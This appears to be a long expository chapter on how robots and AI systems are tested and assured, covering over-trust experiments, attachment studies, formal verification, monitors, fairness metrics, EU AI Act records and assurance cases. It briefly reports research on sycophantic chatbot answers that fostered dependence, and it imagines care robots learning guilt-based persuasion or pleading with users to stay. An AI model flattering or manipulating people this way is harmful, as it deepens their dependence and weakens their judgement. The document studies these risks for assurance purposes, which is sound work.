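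Even good explanations can do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. In a simulated emergency where a robot's directions differed from the movement of the crowd, explanations made people more likely to follow the robot (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*). A robot that gives wrong directions could therefore become more hazardous by gaining a level of transparency.

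### Over-trust in an emergency

The best-known experiment on over-trust used a real robot and artificial smoke. Researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them its true purpose (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each person to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

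While the volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, which had exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. The study's other 16 participants took part in smaller trials of other failures. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

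An evacuation robot is useless if nobody follows it, so the number of followers alone does not measure over-trust. A better measure is the difference between how many people follow a competent robot and how many follow a faulty one. In this experiment the difference was zero, because all 13 people in each group followed the robot. But the groups were small. Even if only 80 per cent of people would follow a faulty robot, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 did (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that over-trust can be common, but only weak evidence of its exact rate.

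The volunteers may also have trusted the experimenters more than the robot, reasonably assuming that a university would not put them in danger. A team could test this by giving the same bad directions on a cardboard sign.

The setting changed the result. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner (2021), who also worked on the smoke experiment, argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers cannot assume laboratory results predict behaviour in a real emergency, and wants experiments with real robots as a basis for the simulations. A manufacturer that tested for over-trust only on a screen might have approved the robot that everyone followed in the smoke experiment.

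There is still no standard way to test whether people over-trust a robot. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda that grew out of a 2020 workshop, found that work on over-trust lacked conceptual clarity and a shared framework. Two manufacturers can therefore both report that they tested for over-trust, but their results can't be compared.

### Deception and attachment in two retirement villages

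Attachment takes longer to test than over-trust. For *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to two English retirement villages. They analysed results from 14 residents aged 61 to 90, who each met the robot eight times over four weeks. In sessions of five to eight minutes, Pepper talked about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds, and a hidden researcher prompted it to continue.

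Ten people met two versions of the robot, one neutral and one that showed emotion, for four sessions each in varying order. When "happy", the emotional version spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger gestures. When "sad", it did the opposite. A control group of four met only the neutral version. Questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions and at a later debriefing measured acceptance of the robot, impressions of it and attachment to it.

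Deception is hard to ask about directly, because people who know they are being deceived are no longer fully deceived. Van Maris and colleagues looked for indirect signs, such as higher ratings of the robot's intelligence after the emotional sessions. The ten people who met both versions of the robot rated them similarly. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over time, but two people averaged about 4 out of 5 at the first measurement and stayed at that level.

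The reassuring result supports only limited conclusions. The eight sessions totalled about an hour at most, and someone with a companion robot at home could spend longer with it on the first afternoon. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. An average also hides strong effects on a few people, whom a risk assessment is meant to protect. If two in 14 residents become strongly attached within four weeks, a care home with 70 similar residents might expect about ten to do so.

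The positive findings also call for caution. The group that met both versions saw Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did (p = 0.046), but the questionnaires covered 13 such qualities. If the robot's behaviour affected none of them, and the 13 comparisons were independent, there would still be almost an even chance of at least one result below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

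In interviews, four people said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had scored low on attachment. Either the questionnaire or the interview remark is a poor guide to how those two would feel when the robot left. Three people, including both of the highly attached ones, judged the robot deceptive but found the deception acceptable because a more machine-like robot would have been unpleasant. So telling people that a robot's feelings are false may not weaken their attachment to it.

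van Maris and colleagues planned for the hazard they were studying. Each participant received a photograph of themselves with Pepper, and contact details in case they wanted to see it again. Any company that tests for attachment needs a similar plan, because a successful test may create the harm.

### Dependence on chatbots

Chatbots allow much larger studies, since researchers don't have to bring a robot to each participant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and socialize less with other people.

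The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so the link between heavy use and loneliness could run in either direction. To test whether long use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign the hours, and an ethics committee might reasonably object to making people talk for as long as four hours a day.

If user validation relies on satisfaction, a company can end up choosing the more harmful version of a system. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, in which some participants received flattering answers about their conflicts with other people. These participants became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also rated the flattering answers as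 better and were more willing to use the model again.

### Proving that a robot follows its rules

User studies cover only the people and situations that researchers include, whereas *formal verification* uses mathematics to cover every situation that a model allows. In *model checking*, a common form of formal verification, a program searches every state that the model can reach for one that breaks a stated rule.

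Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied this to a small humanoid robot with a separate *ethical layer*. The layer simulates the likely result of each available plan, compares the results, and picks a plan for the main controller to carry out. The researchers did not recommend Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but used them as a simple test code because they set clear priorities, with protecting people first, obeying orders second and self-protection third.

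A second robot stood in for a person in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. When the stand-in ordered the first robot towards a dangerous object, the first robot went. When the stand-in itself headed for the danger, the first robot abandoned its order and moved to block the way.

Those were single demonstrations, so Bremner and colleagues also checked the decision rules formally. One property was that whenever the robot chooses plan 1 although plan 2 would follow the order better, plan 1 keeps the person safer. The checker tried every possible combination of inputs. With two plans to compare, the model had 1,192 states and each property took under a minute to prove. With three plans, the researchers stopped the first attempt after a week. They then assumed that comparisons between plans are consistent, so that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. That left 1,708,076 states,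 and each proof took about three days.

The proof covers only how the robot chooses, given the information it has. If its cameras place a person two metres to the left of where she is, the robot can follow every rule and still let her be hurt. Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but one can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". The proof also does not cover plans that the robot never considered. It applies to a model that software extracted from the program, so for full assurance the researchers recommend a tool that checks the program's own code.

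The physical demonstration was also undemanding. The ethical layer updated its plans about once a second, while the stand-in for a person moved at only two centimetres a second. A real person walks at roughly 1.4 metres a second and could cover nearly all of the experiment's 1.5-metre danger distance between two checks.

Proving that a robot follows its rules doesn't help if the rules are wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a simulated smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. Its rules came from the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect to achieve a good one. The designers had given "people are safe" a value of +10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because the lights used electricity. People could not leave in the dark, so turning on the lights was a means to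 their escape. The rules forbade the evacuation because the lights had a negative value, even though the total was +9.

The program had applied the principle correctly, so checking it against the principle would not have revealed the fault. The designers found the fault because they also had a scenario with an obvious right answer, which was to evacuate in a fire. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to approve a system's values, since many people would have approved these without noticing the consequence. They now lean towards treating the electricity as a further result of the lights being on, which would make the evacuation permissible. That seems sensible, but it means that redrawing the diagram can make a forbidden act permissible.

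A check that takes less effort looks for faults in the rules. Dyoub and Lisi, who wrote the rules for a robot whose patient refuses medicine, list four kinds: missing rules, contradictory rules, circular rules that could keep the robot reasoning forever, and redundant rules. They convert the rules into a network and search it for these faults. The search would catch rules that tell the robot both to accept a refusal and to override it, but it would not catch cruel rules that have none of these faults.

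### A monitor beside the main controller

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "governor", similar to BS 8611's independent ethical verification system, that assesses the robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. Nobody can work through every state of a large neural network, but engineers can keep the governor small enough to check and place no limits on what the network proposes.

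A governor that can only veto plans has a serious gap, because a robot can also do harm by failing to act. If someone is walking towards an open lift shaft and the main controller proposes only to carry on vacuuming, a veto leaves the robot with no plan that would help. Bremner and colleagues' layer can therefore generate its own plans.

A proof can show that a robot will meet a requirement before the robot does anything, provided the proof's assumptions are true. A monitor can't guarantee this in advance because it responds to what happens while the robot is running. The two work well together because the monitor can detect when the robot's surroundings break one of the proof's assumptions, and the robot can then slow down or call for help.

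A year without an alarm is poor evidence by itself that a robot behaved well, because the monitor may be unable to recognise bad behaviour. A tester can check this by deliberately feeding the monitor forbidden actions. If it stops 198 out of 200, the team can study the two it missed. The result applies only to the kinds of action that the tester thought of, and the monitor can assess only what it can detect. It is easy to detect that a robot is within half a metre of a woman, but hard to detect that she is beginning to prefer it to her daughter.

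### Systems that keep learning

The amount of retesting a learning robot needs depends on what it learns. BS 8611 sorts robot learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. A care robot might, respectively, learn the layout of a new ward, how to hold a cup more steadily, or a new way to persuade a resident to drink. Strategy learning deserves the most retesting, because the robot may learn to persuade the resident by making him feel guilty.

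Retesting takes many conversations when the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a tester holds 300 conversations with a robot and it never pleads with her to stay. The true rate could still be one in 100, since a robot that pleads that often would have about a 5 per cent chance of not pleading in any of the 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 2,000 such robots each hold ten conversations a day, that is about 200 pleas a day. After an update that might affect the behaviour, the tester has to start the count again.

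Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot that learns its users' values could store them as explicit rules and recheck them against standard scenarios as it learns. It would flag any user preferences that seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics. This could reveal that a robot had learned from one impatient relative to ignore a patient's refusals. The method only works if the robot has explicit rules to check. A system that learns entirely by adjusting a neural network has none, so its makers must rely on repeated testing and a monitor.

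### What a fairness figure measures

Testers can quantify discrimination, but different measures can give conflicting results. In this invented example, a hiring program assesses 500 men and 500 women, and the employer later finds out who could do the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Able to do the job | 200 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 200 | 100 |
| Shortlisted and able | 160 | 80 |
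| Shortlisted but not able | 40 | 20 |

The program shortlists 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.5. Some bias audits required by law report this ratio, and the American rule of thumb treats a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. But able men and able women have the same chance of being shortlisted, 80 per cent (160 of 200 men and 80 of 100 women). Shortlisted men and women are also equally likely to be able, again 80 per cent. The groups differ on a fourth measure, because the program shortlists 13 per cent of the men who can't do the job (40 of 300) and 5 per cent of the women who can't (20 of 400).

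Better programming can't make all these figures equal. If *b* is the share of a group that is able, *h* the share of able people the program finds, and *p* the share of the shortlist that is able, the share of unable people who get through is

b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p × h

This gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.13 for the men and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the women. When *h* and *p* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the results must differ too, unless the program never shortlists anyone who is unable. Someone has to make a moral and legal choice about which inequality matters most.

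The data may be unfair before the calculation starts. Suppose "able" means that a manager gave a good appraisal, and managers underrated 50 able women. If the program shortlisted ten of them, it found 90 of 150 able women, or 60 per cent rather than 80. The chances looked equal only because the appraisals were wrong. The table also cannot show whether the job needed the qualification that excluded so many women.

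*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists a draft IEEE standard, P3198, on how to evaluate the fairness of machine learning. An agreed method should let two testers with the same data get the same figure, though the employer still has to choose which groups to compare.

The choice of which groups to compare can completely hide a difference. If a program considers 100 applicants from each of four groups and shortlists 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 black men and 20 black women, it shortlists 25 per cent of men and of women, and 25 per cent of white and of black applicants. A tester who compared the sexes and then the races would find no difference, even though a black woman has only two-thirds of a black man's chance of being shortlisted.

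## The records and arguments that count as evidence

The assessment file should state which version of a program a fairness figure describes, how many applicants it covers, and when the company chose the pass mark, because an outsider can make little use of the figure if any of these details is missing. Some companies also write an argument for why the file's contents justify using the system.

### One hazard in the file

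For a hiring program, an assessor would expect the file to describe the program and its intended purpose, list the hazards and the people who helped find them, and state the acceptance criteria. It should also include the requirements, the test plans and results (including failures), the residual risks with the names of those who accepted them, and the instructions for customers. After the program goes on sale, the company should add what it learns from logs, complaints and incidents.

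The table follows an invented hazard through the file. "Able" applicants are those whom experienced recruiters judged fit for the job without seeing the program's scores.

| Record | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | 10 January | The program must shortlist able applicants from any group at no less than 0.9 times the rate for other able applicants |
| Hazard | 3 February | The program treats a gap in employment as a weakness, so able people who took time off to raise children may lose an interview |
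| Rating | 17 February | Version 2.2 shortlists 60% of able applicants without a gap and 42% of those with one, a ratio of 0.7; likely and serious |
| Decision | 20 February | Unacceptable; remove employment dates from the data and retrain the model |
| Requirement | 24 February | The ratio for applicants with a gap is at least 0.9 |
| Test result | 20 April | Version 2.3 shortlists 354 of 600 without a gap (59%) and 222 of 400 with one (55.5%), a ratio of 0.94; pass |
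| Residual risk | 25 April | Only 12 people in the test had been away for more than five years, so the effect on them is unknown |
| Sign-off | 2 May | The head of product accepts the risk for version 2.3, provided that employers read every application with a gap of more than five years |
| Monitoring | From June | Twice a year, recruiters judge a random sample of applications and the company recalculates the ratio |

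The dates let an assessor confirm that the company set its limit before seeing any results. The version numbers let the assessor check whether the test covered the version now on sale. If the company now sells version 2.4 instead, it needs a new test or a good reason for relying on the old one.

Version 2.3 may still miss the limit despite its pass, because with samples of this size the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.84 to 1.05. The head of product should have seen that range before signing. An assessor might also ask whether the head of product's bonus depends on the launch date.

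To look for hazards that the company never entered in the file, an assessor can start with a source outside it, such as a complaint from a rejected applicant, and check for a matching entry. Following a recorded hazard through the file does not reveal these omissions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to hiring programs from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The provider will then need four main kinds of record:

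- *Technical documentation*, which the provider draws up before the sale and keeps for ten years after it. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, including the design choices, the origin of the data, the risk management system, later changes, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
- *Logs*, which the system generates automatically while it runs. Providers and the organisations using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different.
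- *Instructions for use*, which tell the employer what the program is for, how accurate it is, when it may cause harm and how people should oversee it.
- *Monitoring after sale*, which follows a written plan. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights can count as a serious incident. If monitoring showed that version 2.3 was discriminating unlawfully, the company might have to report it even though nobody was physically injured.

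The retention periods are poorly suited to this hazard. A woman who learns ten months after her rejection that the program marked down applicants for career breaks could find that the company still has the technical documentation but has lawfully deleted the log of her case. She has no general right to read that documentation, which is written for the authorities.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of these duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and outside assessors must accept. The monitoring plan remains part of the technical documentation, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the rules for hiring programs apply.

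The amendments also cover evidence held by another company. Suppose a firm adapts a general document-sorting system to rank job applicants, which makes the system high-risk. The original provider must give the firm sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The provider is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The firm could then be responsible for the system without having a right under this provision to learn about its weaknesses.

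### EN 18286 and the company's records

EN 18286 is the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of high-risk providers. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow it can now rely on a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

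EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, and a well-organised provider can still sell a discriminatory program, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". In October, EN 18286 was also the only published harmonised standard for the Act, and the others were still in development. For risk management or logging, a provider still has to choose another method and show that it meets the law.

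The October 2025 draft from CEN uses "quality" to mean compliance with the regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In ordinary quality management, the word includes satisfying customers. In the draft's sense, a hiring program that rejects everyone with a career break could be of poor quality even if the employer is happy with it.

The draft has clauses on testing, data, suppliers, changes, complaints and faults. In the file on career breaks, the company would record why it expected the retraining to work, who approved the change and how it planned to detect a recurrence. It would also have to document its strategy for complying with each of the Act's main requirements.

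adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article written during the draft's comment period, explains that the standard may not leave providers to make arbitrary choices, such as selecting from a list of controls as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. That should make it harder for a company to leave out an inconvenient record.

For risks to rights, the draft suggests four ways to verify the controls: consulting people who may be affected or their representatives, testing in real conditions, review by independent experts from several fields, and consulting the public bodies that protect those rights. These would add evidence to the file from people with no stake in the launch. But all four are optional, so a provider could rely on its own tests.

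### prEN 18229-1 and what a system logs

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, or prEN 18229-1, is the draft standard on logging. It was due in February 2025 but reached the enquiry stage only on 28 May 2026, and CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. It has no legal effect yet, and it relies on the risk management standard prEN 18228, which is also a draft.

The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and supervise its daily operation. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features have extra requirements. The provider decides which events to log and reconsiders the choice over time.

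An *event* can be something that fails to happen. If a care robot is supposed to remind a man to take his pills at eight and doesn't, the missing reminder is an event. A log that recorded only the robot's actions would have no entry for eight o'clock, and an investigator could easily overlook the gap.

Under the most useful provision, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This could protect the woman who learns of the discrimination after ten months. But the provider evaluates the hazard, and it may decide that losing an interview is reversible because she can apply for other jobs.

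The draft's idea of traceability is narrow. The logs should let an authority check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If version 2.3 discriminated from the day it went on sale, the logs could show it working as sold. They would reveal the discrimination only if the company had logged enough to compare outcomes across applicants.

### The ethical black box

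In 2017 Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an *ethical black box*, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. RoboTed's data logger is an imaginary example of one.

Winfield and colleagues published a draft open specification for a data recorder for social robots in 2022. The recorder, which can be a separate device or software, securely stores sensor readings, motor activity and control decisions so that investigators can reconstruct accidents and near misses. The draft was a proposal for discussion and did not come from an official standards body.

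Researchers have also staged robot accidents, with volunteers playing the people involved, to practise investigating them. These exercises can show whether the records and the witnesses' accounts together explain an accident, but not whether families will accept a recorder at home or manufacturers will hand over data that could lose them a lawsuit.

How long a recorder can store data depends heavily on what it records. A care robot that saved 200 four-byte readings ten times a second would produce about 0.7 gigabytes a day, so a 64-gigabyte memory card would last roughly three months. Video at two megabits a second would fill the same card in three days. Keeping three months of movement records would help to explain a fall that the family reported late, but it would also somewhat reduce the resident's privacy.

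If the recorder overwrites video after a few hours, the owner should be able to save it after an accident, because the robot may not detect the accident. Access matters as much as storage, because if only the manufacturer can read the recorder, the injured person depends on a company with an interest in blaming her. An independent investigator could hold a second key, with every use logged.

A recorder may not capture harms that develop slowly. It might show that a robot said goodbye sadly to a resident every evening, but someone would have to ask her and her friends whether this made her stop seeing them.

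### Assurance cases

An assessor can read every record in a file and still not know why the company thinks that together they justify using the system. An *assurance case* sets out the reasoning. It has four main parts, illustrated here with a driverless taxi:

- The *claim* is what the company wants others to believe, such as that the taxi is acceptably safe for pedestrians.
- The *context* defines where and when the claim applies, such as a particular district in dry weather.
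- The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. For instance, the company has identified every credible way the taxi could hit someone and controlled each one.
- The *evidence* consists of items such as test results, accident data and expert reviews.

Whether the argument succeeds can depend on the context. Tests on dry roads are good evidence for a service that stops when it rains, but poor evidence for one that runs in all weather. A critic can also use the argument to find where she disagrees. She might accept all the tests and still doubt that the company has identified every credible way its vehicles could hit a pedestrian.

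Safety engineers have used such cases for decades. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led Britain's offshore industry to adopt them formally. Engineers often draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top, supporting claims branch out below it, and the evidence is at the bottom.

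A long argument can be weaker than any of its parts. If a claim depends on ten smaller claims all being true, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### An ethical argument for a driverless taxi

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. It provides a reusable argument template based on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice. Transparency supports these four principles by giving people the information they need to judge the argument.

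Porter and colleagues imagine taxis that carry passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. Their top claim is that this use of the taxis will be ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that the people affected could not *reasonably reject* it. Someone may still object, but the objection counts against the claim only if others should accept it as reasonable.

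The assessors list the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy for each group. Based on the effects that Porter and colleagues describe, part of the result might look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | The taxi may pick up strangers |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Collision, filming, poor detection of some groups | Little chance to opt out |
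| Human taxi drivers | None yet | Loss of work | No say in the change |
| Operator | Income | Legal claims, damage to reputation | None |

Each entry needs evidence. To count cleaner air as a benefit, the operator has to measure the air before and during the service. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The section on autonomy covers whether people can stop a malfunctioning taxi and have the time and knowledge to do so. It also includes the case of a woman travelling alone at night who does not want the taxi to collect a drunken stag party.

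Justice comes last in the analysis but directly supports the top claim. The assessors proceed in three steps:

1. They remove unfair combinations of roles. No group may bear only risks, and any group that bears risks for a minimal benefit must receive compensation. The taxi drivers fail this test, so the city might pay to retrain them.
2. They check that the service does not deepen existing inequalities. It could do so if disabled people cannot use the taxis, or if poorer residents have to go further to find affordable transport.
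3. The affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss the remaining distribution with specialists and adjust it until all of them can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

In the example, residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. If the assessors cannot remove an unfair combination of roles, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the taxis.

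This goes further than most risk assessments, which could let large benefits to passengers outweigh the drivers' losses. The rule that no group may bear only risks is also fairly easy to check, but the result depends on how the assessors divide people into groups. Pedestrians as a whole may gain from safer driving, while blind pedestrians lose because they can no longer hear the cars coming. If the assessors treat all pedestrians as one group, the taxis pass the first step.

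The third step may be too demanding. A single group could hold out for more compensation than it deserves, and someone would have to decide that its objection was unreasonable. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful parties might dominate the discussion, and suggest that participants imagine not knowing their own place in society, which may be difficult for someone representing a particular interest, such as a taxi company's lawyer. The template has not been tested in a real negotiation in this example, because the service is hypothetical. Porter and colleagues also do not settle how to measure psychological harm or set limits for it.

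### Starting from requirements: E-LENS and a defence framework

E-LENS, a web platform from Zhou and Chen, starts with users' requirements for an AI system. The supplier submits evidence that the system meets each requirement. An ethics specialist, called the validator, accepts or rejects each answer, and the supplier can try again after a rejection. A regulator then checks the results.

Zhou and Chen trace one hazard, a wrong explanation of an AI system's decision, from its possible causes to four requirements:

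| Requirement | Method of verification |
|---|---|
| Display an explanation beside each decision | Demonstration |
| Display how faithful the explanation is to the system's real reasons | Calculation |
| Measure faithfulness on data that resemble the real input | Black-box testing, which examines inputs and outputs only |
| Document the methods for producing and evaluating explanations | Demonstration |

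This trail is clear enough for an engineer to start work from it at once. But none of the four requirements sets a minimum for faithfulness, so a hiring program could meet them all while displaying a wrong explanation beside an accurate but very poor faithfulness score. A separate constraint requires the supplier to produce a new explanation if users are dissatisfied, but users may be satisfied with an explanation that is plausible and false.

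A bigger problem is that Zhou and Chen define users as people who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, which for a hiring program means the employer. Rejected applicants seem to belong to the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of how the parties depend on one another. Porter and colleagues would give applicants their own row in each table. Zhou and Chen's shortlisting example shows how the platform works but includes no fairness results.

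In 2025, Ariel Kapusta and colleagues proposed another framework for AI-enabled systems that the US Department of Defense buys. It also builds a case from claims and evidence, and continues throughout the system's life. Its central claim is that a system will achieve its mission without introducing unacceptable risks. This suits a buyer who has to decide quickly whether to put a system into service. It gives less protection to people outside the mission unless someone counts harm to them as an unacceptable risk. Anyone using the taxi template has to consider those people before reaching its conclusion.

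E-LENS could provide detailed evidence for one branch of Porter and colleagues' argument, such as the claim that applicants receive honest explanations. It would be a poor substitute for the whole argument, because an employer's requirements do not determine what is fair to applicants.

### Confirmation bias

A team that sets out to prove its system acceptable tends to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this, and would rather have engineers look for ways a system can cause harm. She also developed the hazard analysis method that Zhou and Chen use to build their assurance cases.

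The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports the objection. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. It had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers, and that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so many years. The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

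Including objections in the case is a stronger remedy than renaming it, which will change little if the same people write it for the same reasons. For each important claim, someone writes down what would make it false, and the claim stands only if the team can answer the objection. In the hiring file, an objector might write, "The recruiters who judged applicants' ability share the program's bias against career breaks." The company would then have to check the recruiters' judgements, perhaps by hiding employment dates from them as well.

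The objector should be independent and should get credit for finding a flaw, even if that delays the launch. Porter and colleagues want affected people to help build and validate the argument, which should bring in objections that engineers would miss. Their template's separate section on confidence justifies the choice of ethical principles but does not test the evidence about the taxi.

E-LENS has a validator to challenge the supplier, but its published process repeats until the validator and regulator accept the answers. It also needs to let them conclude that the system should not go on sale. Rejected answers should stay visible, because an answer accepted on the sixth attempt may reflect a better program or only better wording.

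### Good process and good outcomes

A company can hold every required meeting and sign every form and still sell a harmful product. Records can easily take the place of what they are meant to document. In E-LENS, Zhou and Chen list eight ethical "losses" under transparency, and four of them are losses of documentation. A supplier can prevent all four by keeping proper records, even if nobody outside the company understands the system any better.

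Evidence for a claim is useful only if it would probably look different if the claim were false. Suppose that 20 of 100 hiring programs discriminate seriously, and that 72 of the 80 fair programs and 16 of the 20 unfair ones have tidy documentation, because most companies can hire someone to write it. Of the 88 programs with tidy documentation, 16 are unfair, or 18 per cent. An assessor would have estimated 20 per cent without seeing any documentation, so reading it barely changes her estimate.

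Now suppose she tests the programs on real applications, and 72 of the fair ones and two of the unfair ones pass. Only two of the 74 passing programs, or about 3 per cent, are unfair. She would learn far more from the test than from the files, but she would still need the files to know which version she had tested and whether the company had chosen the applications to suit that version.

Process records are stronger evidence when outcomes are rare or slow to appear. A company cannot wait ten years to learn whether a companion robot harms children before deciding whether to sell it, so a record that psychologists examined the design and that the company acted on their advice is worth having. That record should carry less weight as outcome data become available, and an assurance case that still relies on it three years after launch deserves suspicion.

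One remedy is to attach a measurable outcome to each main claim and decide in advance what result would require withdrawing the claim. The taxi example does this for air quality. In the hiring file, the company could commit to withdrawing version 2.3 if the ratio for applicants with career breaks fell below 0.9 in two successive checks. For a harm that takes longer to appear, such as dependence on a robot, a company could limit the number of customers until the first year's results are in. It would lose sales, but fewer people would be exposed to the harm if its argument was wrong.

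## Review by an ethics committee before work begins

Under BS 8611 or prEN 18228, a company decides for itself whether to go ahead with its product. China's trial measures on AI ethics review instead extend the research ethics committee model to AI research and development, including work inside companies. Under this model, a committee can refuse permission before work begins.

### Dates and scope

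Reports date the measures from 20 March to 3 April 2026. Ten government departments signed the notice on 20 March, according to the copy in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*. The ministry released it on 2 April, and Xinhua reported it the next day. The measures took effect on the day of issue, so if that was 20 March, organisations were bound by them for 13 days before they could read them. Duan and colleagues date the measures from 2 April, which seems fairer.

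On 7 August 2025, the departments had asked for comments on a draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The final version adds privacy to the draft's list of principles and removes intellectual property.

The measures cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. An engineer therefore has to judge whether a project may create such a risk, which is harder than knowing whether a medical study has human volunteers. An engineer who sees no risk may never apply for review.

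China's rules on AI ethics review seem to require an ethics committee only where an organisation's AI research touches ethically sensitive fields, because they refer back to the country's general ethics review measures of 2023, which set that condition. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an English translation of the rules, concludes that the duty covers every university, research institute and company developing AI. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee can't review the work adequately, can apply to an outside *service centre*, which reviews projects for other organisations under government supervision.

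### One application, step by step

Suppose a company with 30 employees wants to develop a companion robot for older people. The robot would chat, remind its owner to take her pills and call a relative if she fell. The company plans to train it on conversations recorded in two care homes, then test it with 40 residents for eight weeks. The company has no ethics committee, so it applies to a service centre.

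The application has three main parts:

1. The *project plan* covers the aims, staff, funding, algorithms, test methods, expected products and intended users. It also explains where the data come from and how the company obtained them.
2. The *ethical risk assessment* comes with plans for monitoring and preventing the risks and for handling emergencies. For this robot, it might cover residents who become dependent, falls that the robot fails to notice, and visitors whom it records.
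3. In a *letter of commitment*, the company promises to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The company still writes its own risk assessment, so the reviewers start from the hazards its staff thought of. The reviewers' main advantage is that they can ask about other hazards and withhold approval until the company answers.

At least five members must attend a full committee meeting, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They may invite non-voting advisers who have no direct interest in the project. A service centre may adapt these arrangements. A geriatric nurse could qualify as an expert in applications, but the measures do not require anyone to consult an older person.

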